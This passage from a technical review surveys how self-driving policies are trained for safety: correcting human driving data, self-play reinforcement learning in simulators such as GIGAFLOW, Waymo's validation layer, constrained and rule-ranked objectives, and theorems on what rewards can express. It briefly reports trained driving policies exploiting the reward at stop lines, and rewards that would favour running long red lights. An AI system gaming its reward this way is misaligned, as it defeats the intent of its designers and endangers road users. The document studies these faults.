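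Rolling stops need a different correction, because training on more stop signs doesn't change the share of drivers who roll through them. Engineers instead have to remove the recordings of drivers who do. Tesla did this, according to *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024), which cites Musk. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this only moves the hand-written code from the car into the preparation of the data, where its bugs may be harder to find. That description is fair, but it also implies that filtering can fix the habit once someone has defined it as wrong.

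The same article questions whether a fleet can deal with hazards by finding and fixing failures one by one. Its example assumes 1,000 kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The fleet would meet about one failure a day, so the article estimates that removing 900 kinds, which would make the system ten times safer, would take about three years. Under these assumptions it would take about six, because new kinds turn up less often as engineers fix the others. Nobody knows whether real failures are divided among so many rare kinds.

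Mobileye selects data too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road. A car could fail in every such scene without much effect on its average loss. Their remedy is to train on the worst kind of scene instead of the average one:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]$$

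Here *s* is a kind of scene a person could name, *G*(*s*) produces variations of it, and ℓ is the loss of the network *f*_θ. An AI agent called Meteor studies the network's failures, proposes a description of what they have in common, and retrieves or generates similar scenes. Those that the network also fails on become training data. Averaging within each kind of scene keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating. The article shows the kinds of scenes Meteor finds but gives no figures for how much the driving improves.

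Tian and colleagues measured the effect of correcting human data and then training with a reward. They marked a recorded drive as unsafe if its time to collision fell below two seconds at any point in the next four seconds. About 35,000 of the 103,000 training samples in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving, were unsafe by this definition. For each unsafe drive, they generated alternatives along the same lane at different speeds and kept the one with the highest benchmark score. They first trained the network to correct unsafe drives and then used reinforcement learning. Higher scores in the table are better.

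| Training | No collision | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the raw data | 98.2 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| With unsafe drives marked and corrected | 98.8 | 98.4 | 80.4 | 88.3 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 98.6 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 89.1 |

Correcting the data made the plans safer but slightly slower, and reinforcement learning then recovered the lost progress while making the plans a little less safe. On DeepAccident, a set of simulated accident scenes, 3.36 percent of the final system's plans led to a collision, compared with 5.13 percent for the best of five other vision-language models. These results support the reply, though the gains on NAVSIM are small and the DeepAccident comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the reward.

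The two-second threshold now partly defines safety, but Li and colleagues found that many encounters below even 1.5 seconds end safely. The reward also has gaps. Its main term, the benchmark score that Zhu and colleagues audited, does not account for whether the car drives in the right direction. A second term is supposed to draw the car towards the corrected trajectory and away from the unsafe one, but it measures only the distance from the unsafe one, so a plan can earn these points by swerving the wrong way. A third term discourages this by rewarding plans that end near the corrected trajectory's endpoint, and the benchmark score also discourages it if the swerve would cause a collision or take the car off the road.

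Training in simulation without human recordings avoids copying human habits. Mobileye relies on simulation for planning because, as Shashua told Techtime, planning takes far more data than perception.

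## How safely policies trained on simple rewards drive

The strongest evidence against Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua comes from simulated cars that learned to drive without recordings of human driving, separate safety rules or enormous penalties. The cars learned by self-play, in which one neural network controls many road users at once and learns from all their experience. As the network improves, the traffic it trains in improves too, which keeps creating new problems that nobody had to script.

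In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy this way at Apple, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW that ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, the simulation covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, for roughly $8,000 of computing.

### What GIGAFLOW rewards

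Each road user has to reach a destination, sometimes by way of other points on the map. These are the terms of its reward, where *w* is a weight that differs between road users.

| Event or behaviour | Points | Range of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(*w* + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −*w* | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −*w* | 0 to 1 |
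| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −*w* per limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Facing against the lane | penalty scaled by *w* | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Straying from the lane centre | penalty scaled by *w* | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | −*w* per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward at more than 2.5 m/s | up to +0.0025 per second | fixed |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | fixed |

The simulator draws the weights at random at the start of each episode. The network is given the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to handle drivers whose intentions it can't see. Some are cautious, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also makes up to 5 percent of road users blind to other vehicles at times and has up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason.

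This reward includes shaping terms of the kind Knox and colleagues criticised, such as those for lane position and speed, and it can favour driving even when the car crashes often. With the highest collision weight, a crash at 20 metres per second subtracts 5 points. If a crash ends the attempt and only the terms for arriving and colliding are included, a car that reaches its destination in more than five out of six attempts scores higher on average by driving than by staying parked.

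The simulator also had to be set up so that the reward did not encourage running red lights. Training discounted later rewards, so a ten-second wait reduced the value of reaching a destination by about 3 percent, and a one-minute wait reduced it by about 18 percent. A car with a red-light penalty of 0.1 would then gain by running a long light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. They found that the policy still waited at longer lights in other simulators.

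### Three million kilometres between incidents

After training, the researchers set the weights for safe driving and let the policy drive among copies of itself. It drove an average of more than three million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before hitting anything or leaving the road. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 argument that keeping the probability of an accident below *p* requires a penalty much larger than 1/*p*. Seventeen and a half years contain about 22 million stretches of 25 seconds, the length of one double merge. By that rule, the penalty should have been far above 22 million, but it was about 5.

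The rule ensures that an unsafe policy scores worse than one that never crashes. A policy trained with a smaller penalty can still be safe, because it would learn to take a risk only if doing so increased its reward. A car that avoids a collision can carry on to its destination, so in most situations the reward for arriving and the penalty for crashing probably favour the same action.

Training also avoided some of the conditions that the 2016 argument assumes. The erratic drivers made hazards more common in training than in the final test. The value network learned to give low values to dangerous positions before a crash occurred, such as a position just in front of a fast-moving car. The researchers also discarded about 80 percent of the training samples because the chosen action had turned out about as well as expected. In a smaller experiment, training without this filter levelled off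 at a lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks.

The 2016 paper's other bound, that learning from accidents takes at least 1/*p* trajectories, still holds. GIGAFLOW's cars drove about 540 times as long in training as they later drove between incidents. But the cost of simulated driving has changed. At GIGAFLOW's prices, a billion hours would cost about $96,000.

The simulated record is still a long way from the fatality targets.

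| Event | Average hours between events |
|---|---|
| Any collision or departure from the road, GIGAFLOW in simulation | 153,000 |
| Road death, American drivers in 2025 | 3 million |
| Fatal accident, Mobileye's target | 1 billion |

Most incidents would not be fatal. American drivers have about 170 crashes for every death. If the same ratio held for GIGAFLOW's incidents, it would go about 26 million hours between deaths, which is nearly nine times as long as human drivers go but only about one thirty-eighth of Mobileye's target. Nobody has shown that the ratio applies to these incidents, though, and the average speed in the test was only about 20 kilometres per hour.

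The test was also easier than driving on a city street. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and the randomised traffic lights, started the cars a minimum distance apart, and inflated each car's perceived size by 10 centimetres on each side. The vehicles were between 2 and 5.5 metres long, so none was as small as a pedestrian. Most importantly, the same cautious policy drove every vehicle.

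### The collisions that remained

The policy was tested on benchmarks developed by others, in traffic it had never encountered. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on val14, a set of 1,118 scenes from the nuPlan benchmark of recorded city driving, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On CARLA's long routes it scored 92, compared with 83 for an expert program with hand-written rules. The policy drove without search or a separate planner.

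Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched every collision in the two benchmarks built from recorded traffic. Of the 15 in nuPlan, nine involved sensor noise or objects that started inside the car, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two involved another vehicle running a red light. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, they counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They judged that the policy could have avoided five of these and was at fault in those five. One of the five happened while the policy was trying to escape a car approaching fast from behind.

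The recorded scenes last eight seconds each and total 98 hours, so five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. When the policy drove among copies of itself, it had one incident of any kind every 153,000 hours. The recorded scenes contain more merges, turns and other interactions than ordinary driving, which must explain part of the difference. Unfamiliar traffic may explain some of the rest. The val14 scenes total less than five hours, so they are even less informative about rare accidents.

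### The successors of 2026

Several groups have since built on GIGAFLOW. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at Applied Intuition, a simulation software company, trained the policy in *TerraZero* on real street maps filled with invented traffic. They added roadworks, crashed vehicles, parked buses and jaywalkers, all following simple rules. The reward is close to GIGAFLOW's, but the penalty for illegally crossing a stop line is always 5 points, the same as for hitting another car at 20 metres per second with the highest collision weight. A car also has to slow to below three metres per second to earn the points for its goal, so it can't earn them by racing past.

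TerraZero scored 94.2 on val14. On InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes with obstacles such as accident sites and roadworks, it scored 70.9, while the best earlier planner, which was rule-based, scored 63.7. TerraZero has no rules or fallback planner to correct its decisions, although the engineers chose its reward weights separately for each benchmark.

Wu and colleagues conclude that progress rather than safety limits the policy's score on InterPlan. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the policy scored 67.1 out of 100 for progress along the route and 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault. If each such collision scores zero, the policy was at fault in a collision in about 15 scenes. The tests are deliberately hard, but that is still too many collisions to treat safety as settled, and the paper doesn't break them down by cause.

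Xiaomi's car division took a different route in *DriveZero* (2026). It first trained a policy called DriveRL, which receives the exact positions of everything around it. By default the other cars follow recordings or a simple car-following formula, so this isn't self-play. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

Here *h* is the penalty for a serious event, *d* is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and *g* is a single bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores *q*, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Multiplying them prevents a good score on one from making up for a bad score on another. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, while the average would be 0.87.

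DriveRL can also search while it drives. It samples up to 64 actions, simulates each one five steps ahead, and replaces its first choice only if another action scores better by a set margin. The search raised its average score over six nuPlan tests from 93.0 to 93.6. Because the search uses the training reward and the network's value estimates, it can correct a poor choice of action but not a fault in the reward.

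| Policy | Score on val14 with reacting traffic | Added step while driving |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based, for comparison) | 92.1 | Rules choose the path |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | None |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | None |
| DriveRL | 94.3 | None |
| DriveRL with search | 94.5 | Short search using the training reward |

Finally, Xiaomi trained a planner that uses only cameras to reproduce DriveRL's driving. With extra simulated data, it scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, which *DriveZero* presents as the first time an end-to-end system has beaten the human driver, who scored 94.8. The human did better on every safety measure, however:

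| NAVSIM measure | Human driver | DriveZero with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| On the road | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| **Overall** | **94.8** | **95.3** |

The system did better because it drove farther. This is a good result for a system that learned without human trajectories, but it doesn't show that the system is safer than a person.

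*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used GIGAFLOW's ideas to train self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy one on real streets. The policies handled junctions without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane. But they did worse than GIGAFLOW on the benchmarks, ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other cars to make room. The paper lists scale and reward design among the main remaining challenges.

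Training at larger scale improves driving. Rowe and colleagues report in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) that more self-play brings proportional gains for policies that drive from sensor input. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8 percent of tests among rule-based traffic, while one trained on 10,000 maps did so in 3.2 percent. With 50,000 maps the rate was 3.8 percent, so adding more maps may no longer help. For a policy trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 percent.

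### Whether a simulator can vouch for a new policy

All these figures depend on simulators, and the 2017 paper on RSS argues that a simulator checked against one policy may be inaccurate for another. In its example, the new policy has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour of confusing human drivers and causing a crash. A simulator that doesn't model the confusion misses these crashes, even though their rate alone is ten times Mobileye's target. On real roads, the first such crash would take an average of 100 million hours to occur, or three billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

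The example doesn't prove that simulators usually miss such behaviour, and it applies to any change of policy, including a change to hand-written rules. Mobileye, which trains its own planner in simulation, faces the same difficulty with anything its separate safety layer doesn't cover.

This objection applies especially to self-play. When every driver is the same network, a car can learn to pull out in front of another because the other will brake. The other copy always does, so the simulator records no incident, but a human driver might not brake. The reliance on cooperation in Tartu is a fault of this kind, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that reward-maximising policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

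One answer from simulator developers is to vary the simulated world so much that the real one falls within its range, which is why GIGAFLOW includes random weights and erratic drivers. Another is to test the policy in places it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sets of maps and found that the choice of maps barely affected their safety scores elsewhere. A policy trained only on American cities drove about as safely in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

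This is good evidence that the policies learned to follow roads instead of memorising them. We can learn little from it about confused drivers, because the other cars in the safety test replayed their recorded movements whatever the policy did. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that randomisation doesn't fully close the gap between simulated and real vehicle dynamics. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that methods for moving policies from simulation to reality are needed before anyone can make claims about the physical world.

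The most direct answer is to make the simulated drivers react as people would. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, rejects simulations that only replay recordings and describes one in which the surrounding traffic responds when Waymo's car swerves or brakes. Records from the road can show whether these responses are realistic for the way Waymo's cars drive now, but not how people would respond to behaviour that no car has yet displayed, as in the 2017 example.

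### What Waymo's road record can show

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company, citing its safety data, says they already make roads safer in the cities it serves. That is enough driving to compare crash rates, since average American drivers would have about 380 crashes over 200 million miles at the rate Feng and colleagues give. A fair comparison also has to account for the kinds of streets involved.

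Waymo has not driven far enough to establish its rate of deaths. At the American rate for 2025, drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have an 11 percent chance of causing none. Mobileye's target corresponds to one death in 30 billion miles, which is 150 times as far as Waymo has driven.

Waymo's safety record also can't be credited to reward-based training alone. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning in two places, as a technique that realistic simulation makes possible and as one of the techniques in its safety checks. It doesn't say how much reinforcement learning contributes to the driving policy. The cars also depend on lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps.

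In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard system checks every trajectory the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says this arrangement is non-negotiable for expanding its service safely, and warns that a single network from camera to steering would be a black box. Another program, the Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving software would risk being evaluated only by itself.

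Waymo's design is close to the structure that Mobileye recommends, but Waymo describes its validation layer as based on AI, so the layer isn't simply a set of formulas that a regulator could inspect. Waymo's experience supports having an independent check, but doesn't show that the check has to consist of explicit mathematical rules. To work out how safe the main system would be by itself, one would need to know how often the validation layer rejected a trajectory and how many of the rejected trajectories would have ended in a crash.

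## Penalties, limits and priority orders

Waymo's validation layer can reject a trajectory for breaking a limit, no matter how much progress the car would make. A reward function adds progress and safety into one total, so enough progress can make up for some danger. This total may not be able to express a requirement like "drive as well as possible, but keep collisions below a given rate". Designers can try to express it by subtracting a penalty for each collision, setting a separate limit on the collision rate, or ranking safety strictly above everything else.

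### A fixed penalty or a fixed limit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise on why a large negative reward for a collision is not the same as a safety constraint. The figures in another exercise show the difference. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the cost may not exceed 8. Suppose the first policy drives fast, the second drives slowly, and the cost is the number of collisions per million kilometres. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the fast policy for its higher return, even though it breaks the limit.

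With a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, the fast policy scores 90 − 12λ and the slow one 70 − 5λ. The slow policy scores higher if λ is above 20/7, or about 2.86, so the designer might set λ to 3. The table adds two invented traffic conditions with the same returns but different costs.

| | Busy traffic | Light traffic | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fast policy | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Cost of the slow policy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
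| Better policy within the limit of 8 | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Penalties that select it | Above 2.86 | Above 4 | Below 3.33 |
| Best share of fast trips | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Return with that share | 78.6 | 86 | 90 |

In light traffic, a penalty of 3 gives the fast policy 63 points and the slow one 58, so the car drives fast and exceeds the limit. A penalty above 4 corrects this, but it also makes the car drive slowly at night, even though the fast policy is within the limit then. The limit is 8 in every condition, but no single penalty works both in light traffic and at night.

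In the last two rows, the car can pick one of the policies at random before each trip. In busy traffic, driving fast on 43 percent of trips brings the average cost to exactly 8 and raises the return from 70 to 78.6. A fixed penalty cannot single out this mixture, because the score of any mixture is a weighted average of the two policies' scores. The best choice is therefore all fast or all slow, except at a penalty of exactly 20/7, where every mixture scores the same, including those that break the limit.

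### How training adjusts the penalty

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost separate from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here *J_R* is the expected return of policy π, *J_C* its expected cost and *d* the limit. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. The most common way to solve the problem, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is to combine the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

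$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty, but the algorithm sets it instead of the designer. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and changing λ according to the latest estimate of the cost. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard update:

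$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\bigr)$$

The penalty rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the busy-traffic example, let the step size α be 0.1 and start λ at zero. The fast policy exceeds the limit by 4, so each update adds 0.4. After eight updates λ is 3.2, and the slow policy becomes the better one. Its cost is 3 below the limit, so each update now subtracts 0.3 until the fast policy is better again. If the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ, it eventually uses the fast one in three of every seven updates, the 43 percent in the table.

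The policies meet the limit on average over these updates, but when engineers stop training they keep only one policy, which may be the fast one. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes large oscillations as a known problem of the method. Policies also break the limit early in training, before the multiplier has risen far enough, though this harms nobody in a simulator.

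Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their version, but it gives little assurance about safety. The theorem bounds how far the policy and the multiplier are from values at which they would stop changing, on average over training. The bound for the multiplier includes the largest possible violation of the limit, so it does not guarantee that the actual violation becomes small.

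### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on average cost still permits collisions if they are rare enough, and it lets a car offset a dangerous junction with many kilometres of easy motorway. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes Feasible Actor Critic, a method that replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the situation, λ(*s*). The penalty can then be high at the junction and low on the motorway. But the method still limits an expected cost, which a network has to estimate from each situation onwards.

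When accidents are rare, that cost is as hard to estimate as before. Suppose the limit is one accident in a billion merges and each update uses a batch of 10,000 simulated merges. A policy that crashes at 100 times that rate will still have no accidents in 99.9 percent of batches. Each of those batches gives an estimated cost of zero, so the multiplier falls slightly. When an accident happens, the estimate jumps to one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the limit.

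### Constrained training in simulated traffic

The collision rates in published driving experiments are too high for this problem to arise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained policies in one town of the CARLA simulator with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Their own method, PPO-LTL, scores violations such as collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings, and uses the Lagrangian to limit the total score.

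| Method | Collision rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.02 | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.1 | 0.170 | 23.6% |

The strict version had 45 percent fewer collisions than plain PPO by this measure, but its cost was 0.25, more than 12 times its limit. These figures are averages of three short training runs, and the standard deviation of the strict version's collision rate was 0.110. The paper also reports collision counts, which were 154.3 for the strict version and 8.0 for plain PPO. It treats a similar count, 164.3, as a sign of reckless driving in another method, but doesn't explain the 154.3. None of the policies drove well enough to show whether a limit makes a competent driver safer.

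Zhang, Zhan and colleagues trained a better driving policy on simulated multi-lane roads with an algorithm called DSAC-H. It calculates one change to the policy that would raise the reward and another that would lower the safety cost, then searches for a compromise that improves both. In 50 scenarios not used in training, the car drove 600 kilometres without a collision. An average American driver would cover that distance without a crash more than 99.9 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence, the test rules out only collision rates above about one per 200 kilometres.

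DSAC-H is also closer to a fixed penalty than to a limit. Its weight on safety is a constant 1.0. Its stated constraint is that the expected safety cost must be at most zero, but no policy can satisfy this because the cost for being near the edge of the road is positive at every position.

Constrained training puts a cost limit in the objective, but on harder tasks it can fail to find a policy within that limit. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested three constrained algorithms on a simulated racing task with a cost limit of 25. All three met the limit at the easiest level, though with low returns. At two harder levels, all three exceeded it, in one case reaching a cost of 133, and their returns collapsed. The paper attributes this to the algorithms reacting to costs only after incurring them.

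### Ranking the rules

Sometimes no policy can satisfy every limit, and the designer has to decide which one the car should break. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers a car that must keep its acceleration low and stay a safe distance from pedestrians. When the car detects a pedestrian late, it can keep that distance only by braking hard enough to break the acceleration limit. A toy car that learned with only the acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the expert driver it copied, because it could not brake hard enough.

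In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) make this decision by ranking rules, a method they developed for the cars of their employer, nuTonomy. Each complete outcome, including the movements of all other road users, gets a score for how badly it violates each rule, with zero for full compliance. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. If every rule ranks above or below every other, this is a lexicographic order, like alphabetical order, in which a later letter matters only when all the earlier ones are the same.

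Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car that is too close to stop. If the car only brakes, it will hit the pedestrian at 20 kilometres per hour. If it also swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but cross a solid line for a second. The rule against harming people ranks above the rule against crossing solid lines, so the car swerves, and nobody has to decide how many seconds across the line equal one injury. Censi and colleagues give the same example with an obstacle instead of a pedestrian.

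A speeding rule that records only whether the car exceeded the limit gives it no reason to slow down afterwards, so Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how long it speeds, or both how long and by how much. For unavoidable collisions with people, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The ranking of rules can be incomplete, which leaves manufacturers free to settle the remaining conflicts. One rulebook from Censi and colleagues ranks clearance above lane keeping, so the car crosses the lane boundary to give a parked vehicle more room, while another reverses the order and keeps the car in its lane.

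In an experiment with nuTonomy's planner, the car's choice of lane depended on the priority order of its rules. In the planner's model of the road, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the highest-ranked rule was to avoid collisions that were the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, a faster collision but one for which it was not to blame.

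A strict priority order also has trouble with small risks. Driving at 30 kilometres per hour is slightly more dangerous than driving at 29, so a car that had to minimise the probability of a collision before anything else would keep slowing down until it stopped. Lower-ranked goals matter only when options tie on the higher-ranked rules. Thresholds can create such ties, for example by counting any clearance above one metre as full compliance, but they bring back the question of how much risk is acceptable.

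NuTonomy used about 15 ranked rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They wanted regulators to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. In *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated cars should follow such ranked rules.

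### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

Limits and priorities are difficult to express in a reward function, partly for mathematical reasons. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, but not on earlier events. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an order of preference over policies, and an order of preference over trajectories. They proved that, for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

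A driving version of their argument needs only two obstacles. The car may pass both on the left or both on the right, but it must not weave between them. The possible drives are LL, RR, LR and RL, where the letters give the side chosen at each obstacle. If the reward at the second obstacle does not depend on the side chosen at the first, the total reward for LL and RR equals the total for LR and RL, so the two acceptable drives cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. This hardly matters in practice, because the designer can include the side chosen at the first obstacle in the description of the situation.

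Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finite environments that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. More importantly for driving, they prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments separately, but not by any single reward in all of them. Light traffic and night driving in the table above are a simple example if the designer can choose only one penalty. A reward that takes account of traffic could use two, but the designer would have to know in advance which conditions need which penalty.

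Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied tasks with several separate rewards, such as one for progress and one for safety. They count a single reward as expressing such a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. They proved that if any single Markov reward does this in a given environment, so does some weighted sum of the separate rewards. A weighted sum is equivalent to the fixed penalty, so it has the same straight line between the fast and slow policies.

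No single Markov reward can express a strict priority order over two rewards, unless one of them treats all policies alike or the two always rank policies in the same or opposite order. Nor can one express "maximise progress, but keep safety above a threshold", unless progress and safety rank policies identically or the threshold makes no difference. These results affect real requirements, such as a regulator's limit on collisions. A reward may still make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some Markov reward, though a designer may have to know the policy to find the reward.

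Their theorem on risk is that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make a car more cautious by replacing the return with, say, its logarithm. This matters less for collisions, which can carry a penalty of any size, than for harms that add up. For example, three bouts of hard braking on one trip may be worse than one bout on each of three trips. The designer can solve this problem by including a count of the bouts in the description of the situation.

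The paper's last theorem concerns requirements about what a car could do, not just what it does, such as "Always be able to stop within the distance you can see." In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as such a requirement. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the requirement doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, a gap that is safe on a dry road may be too short on ice. A designer can include the road's grip in the description of the situation and a formula for stopping distance in the reward, but any error in the formula then carries over to the reward.

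### Always, eventually and exactly once

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "always avoid collisions" or "eventually reach the destination". In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that a discounted reward cannot express "eventually" when the environment's transition probabilities are unknown, even if the reward depends on the whole history. They construct an environment where, for any such reward, there are transition probabilities under which an optimal policy for that reward does not maximise the chance of reaching the goal. They note that the proof can be adapted to "always".

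Discounting causes the problem because it makes distant accidents count less. Suppose each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before and the penalty for a crash is one point. One policy takes a 1 percent risk of crashing on the first step and then drives safely forever, for an expected loss of 0.01. Another has a one-in-20,000 chance of crashing at every step, so it is certain to crash eventually, but its expected discounted loss is only about 0.005. Trips end, which limits this effect, but discounting can still distort driving within a trip. GIGAFLOW had to keep red lights short in training for this reason.

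Averaging reward over an endless drive avoids discounting. If the car earns one point per step until its first collision and nothing afterwards, its expected long-run average reward equals its probability of never colliding. Alur and colleagues proved that average rewards can express both "always" and "eventually" if the reward can depend on whether the relevant event has already happened.

Other goals need more memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward has no memory, a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever gets the same average reward as a car that never visits. They proved that a reward with finite memory is enough for this goal and every other goal in a large class that includes all of linear temporal logic, the most common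 version of the language. An algorithm can then learn the best policy in the limit.

"In the limit" is an important qualification. Alur and colleagues proved that, for safety goals, no algorithm can guarantee a bound, calculated in advance from only the problem's size and the required accuracy, on how often it will output a policy that isn't nearly optimal. This fits the 2016 argument that learning from accidents takes at least 1/*p* trajectories, since *p* can be arbitrarily small.

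### The case for a single reward

Defenders of a single reward can accept all these theorems. They hold the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which this holds. Skalse and Abate summarise them as the standard axioms of expected utility theory plus one about how preferences behave over time. Defenders can argue that a task that violates these axioms may itself be flawed.

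A strict priority order that puts safety first, for example, violates one of the axioms. The axiom implies that if arriving on time is better than arriving a minute late, and both are better than a fatal crash, then some tiny risk of a crash is worth taking to save the minute. People accept such risks whenever they drive, and Mobileye's "reasonable risk" on a residential street is one of them. On this view, the priority order misdescribes what people want.

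The defence is weaker against limits. A regulator who caps the collision rate needn't believe that a car just above the cap is much worse than one just below it. The cap is useful because people can agree on it and check it, and it stays the same when traffic changes. Training determines what collision rate a penalty produces, and that rate depends on the traffic. The theorems therefore give a good reason to state limits separately, but they don't rule out a well-chosen reward producing a safe driver. Memory or a fuller description of the situation removes several of the obstacles, and GIGAFLOW rarely crashed in simulation despite its small penalty.

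### Rewards derived from rules and proofs

Engineers can also generate the safety part of a reward from a formal specification. Mehdipour and colleagues give this example of a traffic rule in temporal logic:

$$G\bigl(\text{pedestrian on the road} \rightarrow (\text{slow down}\; U\; \text{pedestrian on the sidewalk})\bigr)$$

*G* means "always" and *U* means "until", so the car must slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the road and stay slow until the pedestrian has reached the sidewalk. PPO-LTL translates such formulas into automata, which provide the memory that a Markov reward lacks. The automata track the drive and produce a cost when the car breaks a rule.

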